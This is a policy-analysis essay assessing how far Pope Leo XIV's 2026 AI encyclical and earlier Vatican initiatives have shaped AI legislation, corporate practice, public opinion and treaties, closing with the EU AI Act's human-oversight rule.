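The bishops' hospital directives and the film code both depended on people who could refuse, namely ethics committees and mission directors in hospitals and Joseph Breen in film. The Vatican first asked technology companies to sign up to its principles in 2020, with a pledge that nobody enforced. Leo XIV asked for binding law in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and released ten days later. By early December, politicians had praised it, attacked it and read it aloud, but no legislature appears to have copied any of it into a statute.

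### Private talks and a public pledge

Since 2016 the Vatican has invited executives, engineers, lawyers and theologians to yearly private talks called the Minerva Dialogues. In March 2023 Pope Francis warned the participants against letting algorithms judge people. He said that the data may carry society's prejudices and that a person's past conduct should not deny them the chance to change. The talks leave almost no public record, so if an engineer changed a product because of them, historians would know only if the engineer said so.

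The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body on bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. Cisco joined in 2024. The signatories endorse six principles, but they submit to no audit, file no reports and face no penalty if they ignore the principles.

Microsoft had already published six principles of its own two years earlier, in a book called *The Future Computed*.

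| Rome Call (2020) | Microsoft (2018) |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Inclusiveness |
| Responsibility | Accountability |
| Impartiality | Fairness |
| Reliability | Reliability and safety |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security |

Microsoft could therefore sign without promising anything new. The similarity may mean that the company influenced the Vatican's text, or that both drew on lists of principles then circulating among AI ethicists. Either way, a Microsoft policy that follows the six principles is not evidence of papal influence.

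The signatories changed one practice soon afterward, the sale of facial recognition, but the pledge probably had little to do with it. The Rome Call had named facial recognition as a technology that needed regulation. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell its version to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own product in the same week. All three were responding to the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer.

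Francis later went beyond pledges and warned in 2023 of a "technological dictatorship" unless governments adopted a binding international treaty, according to Quartz's *The Pope has a message for AI executives*. Leo XIV took up the subject within weeks of his election in May 2025. In a message to technology executives that June, he asked for an ethical framework for AI, according to *Pope Leo wades into business regulation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

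### *Antiqua et Nova* and the weapons talks

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and culture published *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025 with Francis's approval. *Antiqua et Nova* mainly argues that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, because human intelligence belongs to a living body, develops through relationships and seeks truth, while an AI system performs tasks. It follows that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility, so people remain responsible for whatever they decide with its help. The document also calls it a serious wrong to pass an AI system off as a person.

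The text is a note from two departments, so it ranks below an encyclical. In practice, Catholic organizations that had to choose software before Leo wrote used it as a reference.

The Vatican's campaign on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, is older. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The Holy See is a party to the treaty, so its diplomats take part as full members. They have argued that a machine cannot make the moral judgment that killing requires, and have asked for a binding treaty and a moratorium until one exists. But the forum decides by consensus, and several military powers, including Russia and the United States, have resisted a ban. After twelve years of talks, there was still no treaty when Leo signed his encyclical.

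Francis brought the same demand to the G7 leaders in June 2024. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told them. That December the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons. As with the nuclear ban treaty, Austria and a campaign by non-governmental organizations had done most of the work to bring about the vote.

### What Leo XIV asked for

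*Magnifica Humanitas* is more than 42,000 words long, and much of it concerns what a human being is. The policy demands take up only a few paragraphs.

In paragraphs 105 and 106 Leo asks for accountability at every stage of an AI system's life, because several firms usually share the work. One company trains a general model, another builds a hiring tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to reject applicants. If a rejection is unjust, each can blame the others. Leo writes that abstract appeals to ethics are not enough and asks for strong laws, "independent oversight", users who understand the technology, and politicians who do their part. These requests are much stronger than those of the Rome Call, whose signatories oversee themselves.

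Paragraph 107 is about alignment, the work of training an AI system to behave according to intended goals and values. Leo's objection would stand even if the training worked perfectly, because an aligned system follows someone's values, and he sees a danger when "morality is determined by a few". Anthropic had already tried one remedy in 2023, when it asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the results. However, the company designed the exercise and chose what to do with the answers. Voting is also an awkward remedy for a pope to recommend, because the Church does not think that a majority can make a wrong act right. Paragraph 107 is clearer about the problem of who should choose a model's values than about how to solve it.

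In paragraphs 108 to 110, Leo treats data as a shared good, following the older principle that the earth's resources exist for everyone, and calls for "disarming" AI. He means more than weapons, which he discusses ninety paragraphs later. Anthony Granado, a senior official of the American bishops' conference, explained the term as slowing AI down. Wagman (2026), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, paired it with regulating AI in the service of humanity. Slowing AI and regulating it are different policies, and a legislator could support one without the other.

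Paragraphs 151 to 156 call for safeguards for jobs, and paragraph 155 includes Leo's claim about what Catholic initiatives did for labor law. Paragraph 164 calls for people to be able to contest decisions that automated systems make about them. To do so, a person must find out that a machine was involved, learn the reason for the decision, and reach someone with the authority to change it.

In paragraph 200 Leo insists that lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". If software proposes a hundred targets an hour to one officer, who can stop any strike by pressing a button, the officer has 36 seconds for each. That control might count as effective, but hardly as self-aware, because the officer has no time to consider what each approval means. The American military's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human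 judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders much more room to decide what is appropriate than Leo's standard does.

Most of these demands had precedents.

| Demand | Paragraphs | Earlier rule or proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability, law and independent oversight | 105–106 | European Union AI Act (2024), for systems it classes as high-risk |
| A wider share in choosing AI's values | 107 | Company experiments with public input, from 2023 |
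| Data as a shared good; "disarming" AI | 108–110 | European Union Data Governance Act (2022), in part, on reuse of data |
| Safeguards for jobs | 151–156 | United States Senate bill on reporting jobs lost to AI (2025) |
| Contestable decisions | 164 | European Union data protection law, in force since 2018 |
| Human control of lethal force | 200 | Proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons, from 2013 |

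The precedents make influence hard to trace. If a parliament passes a right to contest automated decisions in 2027, its drafters will more likely have copied the European rule than the pope. The phrase "human control" is also hard to attribute to the Church, because campaigners against autonomous weapons have used it since 2013. "Self-aware" is easier to trace because it is an unusual way to describe control. If a treaty used it, that would be good evidence that someone involved in the drafting had read paragraph 200.

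The day after he signed, Leo also created a commission on AI that joins seven Vatican bodies under a rotating coordinator, according to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026).

### Bills, votes and treaties

Soon after the release, Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said the encyclical would not drive "any sort of legislation", though it might shape debate. National Catholic Reporter contrasted this with politicians' interest three months later. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, met the pope with a congressional delegation. He then wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, asking how they planned to align their technology with the encyclical. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs of it aloud at a press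 conference. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany, a Catholic, said he would take it on his summer vacation.

These are signs of attention. Khanna's letters come closest to government use of the text, but a congressman's letter cannot compel a company to answer such a question.

Lobbyists for the American bishops were more hopeful. In *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (2026), Granado told the National Catholic Register that everyone he met was excited about the pope, but also that Congress had passed no AI legislation. That was a slight overstatement, since a 2025 law requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The United States did, however, lack a general AI law.

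The bishops' immediate goal was passage of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to protect users under 17 and would cover some chatbots. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House had never voted on it. The current bill had 76 Senate sponsors and had been stuck since 2025. With that much support already, an encyclical that won over a few more senators would not have moved it to a vote. The bishops could, however, add pressure on the leaders who decide which bills come to a vote.

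More than a dozen bishops went to the Capitol on 16 September to apply that pressure (Scanlon, 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*). The timing was poor, as members were about to leave town until after the November elections. Some Republicans backed President Donald Trump's preference for letting companies regulate themselves, while some Democrats wanted new rules.

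Other bills that Catholics supported also began before the encyclical. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced their bill on reporting jobs lost to AI in November 2025. Minnesota's Catholic conference supported two measures in the state's 2026 session. The legislature passed a law requiring parental consent for social media accounts for children under 16, but a ban on recreational chatbots for minors failed. The regular session had to end by 18 May, a week before Leo released the text, so neither outcome can be attributed to it. After the release, Minnesota legislative staff asked for a chaplain to lead a study group on the encyclical.

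Two White House actions might reflect the Church's influence, but neither is convincing evidence of it. Granado saw a change of attitude in an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to models that might pose security risks, but he attributed the change to an internal debate and did not claim that the pope had caused it. *Trump pushes ahead on AI in face of ongoing concerns* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that Trump and technology executives agreed on 29 September to voluntary safety standards that let independent auditors assess AI systems. These auditors resemble the "independent oversight" of paragraph 106. But several technology leaders had called for a slowdown to set up safeguards, and an agreement that companies can abandon is closer to the Rome Call than to the law Leo wanted. Trump also dismissed warnings about AI that week as "phony threats".

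*Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, claimed that the encyclical was having an early effect on "Trump's Washington". Part of its evidence is a dinner at which Archbishop Caccia, the pope's ambassador to the United States, said a prayer and asked guests to keep the human person at the center of every choice. An ambassador who can address such a gathering has some access, but to judge the encyclical's effect, we would need to know what guests did differently afterward.

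The Holy See had a more direct role in one AI treaty. It was one of eleven non-member states that took part in negotiating the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to respect human dignity, provide oversight and give people a way to challenge decisions that affect their rights. These provisions match Catholic teaching, but nearly all the other negotiators would have accepted them too, so we can't infer from them who proposed them. The negotiators also exempted national defense, the field in which the Vatican's demands are most specific.

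Catholics have since begun to base policy requests on the encyclical. On 2 June the Jesuit Conference, which represents the order in Canada and the United States, wrote to Congress with proposals on inequality, defense, children and workers' rights, and planned meetings with members and their staff, according to America Magazine. In August Leo told Catholic legislators that sound laws should protect privacy, require transparency and ensure that no single ideology or interest "dictates the values" built into AI systems, Angelus News reported. In the same speech, according to Fortune (2026), he described "a subtle form of domination" in which algorithms determine who is seen and platforms answer to no one. On the formation view, any results would come from work like this, but a few months is too soon for them to appear in statutes.

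### Public opinion

The Economist and the polling firm YouGov surveyed Americans from 29 May to 1 June, starting four days after the release. Scanlon reported in *Poll* that 83 percent agreed with the pope that AI systems do not feel joy or pain or know love, work and friendship from within. Sixty-one percent agreed with him that AI can do good as long as human dignity is protected, and 65 percent said the technology was advancing too quickly.

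YouGov (2026) lightly edited statements by Leo and by AI leaders and critics and did not tell respondents who had made them, so people did not know when they were agreeing with the pope. This was a sensible way to find out what people think of an idea, since Leo's popularity could not sway the answers. But the poll does not measure his influence, which a survey experiment could have done. The 83 percent mostly shows that few Americans believe chatbots have feelings, which is little help to a legislator deciding what to regulate.

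Americans were uneasy about AI well before the encyclical came out in May 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, a rise that no papal document explains, and was 50 percent in 2025. In April 2026, the Elon University Poll found that far more North Carolinians opposed than supported hypothetical data centers, and its director told the Herald-Star (2026) that many Americans already shared some of Leo's unease. A University of Pennsylvania study this year found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

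Later polls found similar worries. *Voters concerned about AI advancement, data center construction, polls show* (Scanlon, 2026) collects several from September, in which the economy still ranked above AI. On 1 October the Associated Press and the research center NORC reported that 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. These pollsters asked different questions from those in the June survey, so the results can't be compared directly.

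No pollster seems to have published a poll that asked Catholics and non-Catholics the same question about AI both before and after 25 May, which is the comparison needed to measure the pope's effect on Catholic opinion. The sample would have to be large, because an ordinary national poll of 1,500 adults includes only about 300 Catholics, and comparing two such polls could miss a change among them of less than about 8 points. The effect of the pope's calls would also be hard to separate from that of technology leaders' calls for a slowdown, which reached the public in the same months.

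Smith (2026), in *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*, a Pew report, found that 78 percent of American Catholics viewed Leo favorably in the week after the release, down from 84 percent in the summer of 2025. Leo and Trump had spent part of the year in open dispute over the war in Iran, and Catholics split by party over who was at fault. That dispute is a likelier cause of the drop than a text a week old, although conservatives did lose some confidence in Francis after *Laudato Si'*.

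### Companies and Catholic institutions

The company with the closest ties to the clergy is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Christopher Olah, one of its founders, spoke beside the pope at the encyclical's release. According to National Catholic Reporter (2026), Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and he and Olah, an atheist, both argued for cooperation between the Church and the industry on safeguards. Earlier, in January 2026, Anthropic had published a constitution, a statement of the values it trains Claude to hold, and thanked two Catholic clergymen among its outside readers: Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture department, and Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley.

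The readers may have changed something, but an outsider would need the drafts to know. Paragraph 200 also did not lead to the company's best-known restriction on weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by trying to cut it out of defense work. In the lawsuit that followed, a group of Catholic moral theologians filed a brief on the company's side, supporting a rule it had already adopted.

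Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft but no longer runs it, wrote in August that he was "fascinated" by the encyclical and that it laid a strong foundation for the work ahead. None of the eight companies that received Khanna's letters is known to have changed a product or a written policy because of the pope.

Employees may use the encyclical before their employers do, to request religious exemptions from using AI at work. *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* (Gil, 2026) describes Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina whose employer granted her request for such an exemption in May. Maus is a Unitarian Universalist, and she won the exemption before Leo published the encyclical. American law protects any sincere religious belief, whether or not a church officially teaches it, so a Catholic did not need the encyclical to make such a request, though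 it might make the request easier to believe. But an employer could point out that Leo asks for AI to be regulated and has not told Catholics to avoid it.

Rules have appeared faster inside Catholic institutions. Vatican City, where the pope is head of state, has had its own AI guidelines since January 2025. They forbid discriminatory uses and set up a five-member commission to supervise the rest. In December 2025 the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, announced a grant of about $50 million to develop a Christian approach to AI ethics. Leo told the priests of Rome in February 2026 not to let AI write their homilies. In April 2026 Catholic Charities USA told its network's agencies, in the *AI Ethics Guide for Catholic Charities 2026* (2026), to judge AI tools by subsidiarity and the other principles of the social teaching, a standard it took from *Antiqua et Nova*.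 It promised to revise the guide as the technology changed.

All of these steps came before *Magnifica Humanitas*, but most came after *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Charities guide names as a source. *Antiqua et Nova* is therefore more likely to have had a practical effect so far, though it ranks lower. Whether staff follow the new rules is unknown, because nobody publishes figures on how parish offices or food banks use chatbots.

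The American bishops responded directly to the encyclical. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops' Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the new body as an answer to Leo's appeal for cooperation and describes the committee's meeting with technology firms and specialists. The Catholic Herald's *US bishops establish task force on artificial intelligence* lists the task force's subjects as human dignity, religious liberty, democratic institutions, workers, families and vulnerable people. At the bishops' November meeting in Baltimore, the task force urged regulation and protections for workers, according to Newsday's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026).

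### The objections

David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, praised Leo for writing that AI must serve human dignity. He then asked how, if governments gained sweeping power over AI in the name of safety, anyone could stop them from using it to censor and spy on citizens. The worry is reasonable, and Leo partly shares it. He objects to any small group deciding what an AI system values, and a government ministry can be such a group. His answer is independent oversight, but that helps only where courts and regulators are independent of the government, and in many countries they are not.

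The investor Peter Thiel said that the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. A Fox News opinion piece, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, described Leo as an ally in Senator Bernie Sanders's "war against AI". Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic in an administration that opposes strict rules, praised the encyclical. These reactions fit the filter view, since those who disliked Leo's conclusion either quoted the sentence about dignity or attacked him.

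A different complaint is that the text is too vague to act on. A regulator carrying out paragraph 106 would still have to decide which systems to cover, who may inspect them and what happens to a company that fails. Khanna's letters illustrate the problem, because he asked the companies to say how they would comply, which lets each one decide what compliance means. Supporters regard the generality as a strength. Dobrygowski (2026), in *Can the Pope’s Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance?*, read the text as a rallying cry for good governance. In *How Pope Leo's encyclical letter could influence emerging global AI regulation*, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, thought it could reinforce existing calls for privacy, labor and transparency rules, though his opinion piece cites no regulator who has used it. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from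 the Washington policy institute CSIS, argued that Leo had exposed a gap in American leadership and that both parties should take up his questions. *Rerum Novarum* was vague too, which left John Ryan to put a figure on the living wage.

Some critics fear that companies gain more from the Vatican than it gains from them. The Associated Press report *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) describes an occasion at which the pope condemned harmful uses of AI while the founder of an AI company sat with him. A photograph like that can help a firm that wants customers and regulators to see it as the responsible one. Microsoft and IBM got a similar benefit from the Rome Call without having to show that they had followed it. Paragraph 107 makes the case more awkward, because Anthropic's staff are among the few who decide what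 a widely used system treats as moral.

Olah publicly admitted that AI companies work within "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Wagman took this and similar remarks by Anthropic's chief executive as grounds for governments to step in. Legislators can quote such a statement if the company later opposes a bill. But making one demands much less of a company than accepting an inspector, so the better test of the relationship will be how Anthropic and the others behave when a strict bill comes to a vote.

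Critics also ask why anyone should take advice on accountability from the Catholic Church, whose bishops concealed the sexual abuse of children for decades. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, called the question fair but argued that a close reading of the encyclical shows Leo understands those failures. Understanding them does not make the Church a good model, and its history weakens its authority to lecture others. But that history also supports Leo's claim that powerful institutions need overseers they do not control, because much of what the public knows about the abuse came from journalists, prosecutors and government inquiries after the Church's own procedures had failed.

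### Other churches and religions

Several Protestant bodies took positions on AI before the Vatican did. In April 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The signers accepted military uses of AI but called for human oversight or review of any lethal action, and denied that people can hand moral responsibility to a machine. The World Council of Churches, which links most of the large Protestant and Orthodox churches, criticized the unregulated development of AI in June 2023.

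Steven Croft, the Church of England's bishop of Oxford, sat in the House of Lords and helped write the five principles that its committee on AI proposed in April 2018. One was that no AI system should have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings", a firmer rule than most governments have accepted. But a Lords committee can only recommend, and Parliament did not turn the principles into law.

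In 2019, the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines, which holds people responsible under Jewish law for what their machines do. Muslim efforts have involved governments more directly. In 2024, ICESCO, an organization of more than fifty states with large Muslim populations, backed the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World, which frames AI ethics in terms of Islamic values. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist lay movement that began in Japan, has campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

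The Rome Call brought some of these groups together. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it at the Vatican in January 2023, and the archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed in April 2024. That July, representatives of eleven religions, including Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs, met in Hiroshima, where sixteen more leaders signed. This broad support is useful to politicians who do not want to appear to be acting for one church. But none of the new signatories builds AI systems or can inspect the companies that do, so the pledge's main weakness remains.

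*Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a small meeting in Washington that June where religious leaders from several faiths discussed *Magnifica Humanitas*, including its call for "digital sobriety", with computer scientists and policy experts. A project run by the Future of Life Institute, a secular organization that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, convened the meeting.

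## Would the routes that worked before work for AI?

Leaders of many faiths have signed principles for AI, but a principle changes a law or a product only when someone with power over it acts. Admirers of *Magnifica Humanitas* often expect such action because they think it followed Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. *The Pope Just Published the Most Consequential AI Ethics Document of 2026*, from the newsletter ethicore (2026), credited Leo's letter with contributing to Christian democratic parties, unions and welfare policies. It called the passage from papal teaching to law "a documented historical process", but conceded that conditions are different now.

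### The argument from precedent

The argument has four premises:

1. Catholic social teaching changed laws, opinions or institutions in the past.
2. It did so by routes that historians can identify, such as drafters, unions and boycotts.
3. Those routes are open for AI.
4. There is time to use them before governments and companies settle the important questions.

If all four are true, the Church could influence AI, though it might still fail to.

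The best objection to the claim that Catholic teaching shaped past policy is that most of the laws would have passed anyway. Belgium, which had a Catholic government, was the last of seven countries to compensate injured workers. Defenders can point to cases where it is easier to estimate what would have happened without Catholic involvement. Hollywood accepted a strict reviewer within months of a Catholic boycott, after a decade of avoiding one, and sterilizations fell by about a third in hospitals that became Catholic. These cases show only that Catholics could get someone to stop doing something. A ban on machines that choose human targets would be a similar request, but independent inspection of AI companies would require a government to create an inspectorate, fund it and give it powers.

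These routes may look reliable only in hindsight, because historians find them by starting from a success and working backward. The same routes often led nowhere. Two Catholic justices voted against the minimum wage in 1923, and Massachusetts Catholics helped defeat a child labor amendment the next year. Still, where the Church succeeded, the people in charge usually needed something that Catholics could give or withhold, such as ticket money in 1934 or public calm in Manila in 1986. The Pentagon needed nothing from the bishops in 1983 and kept its weapons. Edwin O'Hara is a partial exception, because he had little to bargain with in Oregon and succeeded largely by doing work that nobody else was doing.

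Whether these routes would work for AI therefore depends on what a company or government would lose by ignoring the Church, or on whether Catholics can do useful work that others have neglected.

### Drafters, unions and parties

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral theologian who helped develop the Rome Call, may be the closest living counterpart to John Ryan. In January 2024 he became chair of an Italian government commission on AI and the news media, and he also served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. In September 2025 Italy passed a national AI law that reserves court rulings for judges and medical decisions for health professionals. Benanti may have influenced the law, but the EU's AI Act already required human oversight of many AI systems used in courts and medicine, and judges and doctors had their own reasons to want these clauses.

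Bishops also have a formal channel into EU policy, because the EU's treaties require its institutions to hold regular dialogue with churches. They could still use it to try to shape guidelines under the AI Act. According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a data policy think tank, the European Commission has yet to issue guidelines on several requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management.

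In Washington, Catholics are less involved in drafting legislation. The Jesuits' letter to congressional leaders, described in Desciak's *Jesuits to Congress* (2026), offered policy ideas, whereas Ryan gave legislators finished bills. Few people on a bishop's staff have the technical training to draft an AI inspection law. Universities such as Notre Dame could supply that training, but probably not in time for the next few sessions of Congress.

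Unions are already active on AI, mostly without the Church. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association also signed it. On 4 March, almost three months before Leo released his encyclical, the Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) presented the coalition as a mix of conservatives and progressives. Ryan and O'Hara found a similar ally in the Consumers' League, which was already active when they joined it.

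Strikes have produced AI rules faster than any encyclical has produced a labor law. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and most engineers who build AI models do not. They still have some power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025.

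Europe's Christian democratic parties survive, but they now offer the Church less influence on policy. In November 2025, a European Commission led by a Christian Democrat, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, negotiators agreed on the delay on 7 May 2026, 18 days before the encyclical came out, which left almost no room for papal influence. Leo had asked for strong laws, but nobody reopened the deal, and national governments gave final approval on 29 June, five weeks after the encyclical.

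### Buyers and boycotters

The Church runs more than 5,000 hospitals and 200,000 schools worldwide, by the Vatican's count, and can set rules for them without anyone's permission. Bishops could forbid Catholic hospitals to buy diagnostic software unless doctors can see the reasons for its recommendations and overrule them. Catholic systems run so many American hospitals that a supplier might build those features for every customer to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions.

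This is the Church's firmest route, but its reach is limited because a hospital's contract binds the firm that sells the software, not the laboratory that trained the underlying model. The American bishops also missed an opportunity in November 2025, when they revised their hospital directives and mentioned AI only in a footnote. Their previous revision was in 2018, so a similar gap would put the next one in 2032, though they could amend the text sooner.

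Consumer pressure worked on films because Catholics bought a large share of the tickets and could easily see a different film, or none. AI companies earn much of their money from businesses, and an employee whose firm uses a chatbot cannot easily boycott it. Companion chatbots for children are closer to films, because a Catholic parent can cancel the subscription. Bishops could still ask families to avoid these chatbots, and they already want legislation on them.

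Joseph Breen's seal of approval also needed a gatekeeper, the big studios' theaters. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the app stores and the few companies that rent out computing power, which could refuse to carry a model that had not passed an independent test. They have shown no sign of agreeing to do so, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download could bypass them. The independent audits that technology executives accepted in September 2026 come closer to a seal, but a company can refuse one without losing its customers.

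The comparison is also a warning, given what Breen's office kept off the screen. A single body that approved AI systems before release would probably suppress some things its own supporters would have wanted, particularly if it judged what a system may say as well as whether it is dangerous.

### Diplomats and public opinion

The Holy See has a seat in the talks on autonomous weapons, which the US bishops of 1983 never had in arms negotiations. But any military power can block a consensus in those talks. Supporters of a ban could move to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear ban treaty did, but the main military powers probably wouldn't sign the resulting treaty. The Vatican did better in 1962 and 1963, when it carried messages between the superpowers and asked Norman Cousins to visit Moscow, a role that requires both sides to trust the messenger.

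The evidence from *Laudato Si'* and the 1983 letter gives little reason to expect Leo to change many people's opinions about AI for long. He may not need to, because a majority of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly. But he could change how much they care when a bill is before Congress. A speech during the week of a vote would probably do more to make them care than an encyclical published months earlier, but American Catholics split by party over Leo's dispute with Donald Trump, and a speech about a pending bill might split them again.

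### Few companies, two rival powers and many religions

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. That could help a church, since a few executives are easier to reach than thousands of factory owners, and the film code depended on five big studios. But executives who would accept a limit may fear that a competitor will not, and they answer to investors who don't depend on the bishops' support. A law binding every company in a country would remove the fear of domestic competitors.

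A papal appeal would not remove the rivalry between the United States and China. According to RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), Leo wants AI freed from "the mentality of 'armed' competition". Governments heard similar appeals about nuclear weapons for sixty years but agreed to limits mainly when both sides wanted them. Catholics make up less than 1 percent of China's population, and the state supervises their clergy. The Holy See has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, only an agreement on appointing bishops that runs until October 2028. Leo is also an American in open dispute with the American president, so neither government seems likely to want his mediation.

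Geography adds to the problem. Christopher Olah of Anthropic said at the encyclical's release that AI development is "concentrated in a handful of wealthy nations", according to National Catholic Reporter. About 70 percent of Catholics live in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and so do some of the governments most likely to listen to bishops. Those governments can decide how the police or a welfare office may use an AI system, but they have much less say over how a company in California or Hangzhou trains it.

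Religious groups disagree too. Southern Baptists have accepted military AI under human oversight, while the Vatican wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, credited divine providence with his country's nuclear weapons in 2023, and he is unlikely to press Russia to accept limits on new weapons. There is also goodwill between churches. *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas* (Hatch, 2026) introduced the letter to Baptist readers, and *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Hedges, 2026) interpreted it as an attempt to start a worldwide discussion with other religions and technology firms. Almost all religious groups can agree that people remain responsible for what machines do. The German churches had the most influence on embryo law when they agreed, but they agreed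 on particular clauses, and no comparable list of clauses exists for AI.

### Whether there is time

Massachusetts passed the first American minimum wage law 21 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and Congress passed the federal one 47 years after it. The same intervals counted from May 2026 would end in 2047 and 2073.

| Earlier case | Time it took | The same interval from May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
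| *Rerum Novarum* to the federal minimum wage (1891–1938) | 47 years | 2073 |
| *Rerum Novarum* to the first state minimum wage (1891–1912) | 21 years | 2047 |
| First IVF baby to Germany's embryo law (1978–1990) | 12 years | 2038 |
| Ryan's *A Living Wage* to Oregon's law (1906–1913) | 7 years | 2033 |
| Proposal of the EU AI Act to its first high-risk rules (2021–2027) | 6 years 7 months | Early 2033 |
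| Bishops' film committee to the compulsory seal (1933–1934) | About 8 months | Early 2027 |

AI moves much faster than most of these routes. In 2025 the research organization METR estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and faster in the latest years of its data. At the seven-month rate, if agents could complete day-long tasks when Leo released his encyclical, they could complete tasks about six days long when the first of the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027 (about 2.6 doublings in 18 months). Ryan's timetable of 21 years would allow 36 doublings, a factor of nearly 70 billion. No trend of this kind lasts that long, but a movement that slow would be legislating for a technology that nobody can now describe. The EU had this problem on a much shorter schedule, when ChatGPT appeared 19 months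 after the Commission proposed the AI Act and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

Some Catholic campaigns were quick, which supports the time premise. The film boycott took months, and the Philippine bishops got the clause on unborn life into the constitution within a year of Marcos's fall. Early rules can also last, as that clause has. But the Church had strong leverage in both cases, and it has little over AI companies. Counting from before 2026 supports the premise less well. The Vatican's private talks with technologists began in 2016 and the Rome Call dates from 2020, but even 21 years from 2020 is 2041. There is time for rules in Catholic hospitals, for diplomacy and for amendments to bills already under discussion. There is probably not time to train a generation of Catholic legislators before the first important laws, though such legislators could still revise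 them.

### Human oversight has support from elsewhere

Human oversight means that people can understand, check, correct and stop what an automated system does. Of all Leo's requests, it is the likeliest to become law, largely because others got there first. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the AI Act's rule on it. A company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

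- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article also sets no minimum time for each decision, so a clerk who rushes might still comply with much of it.

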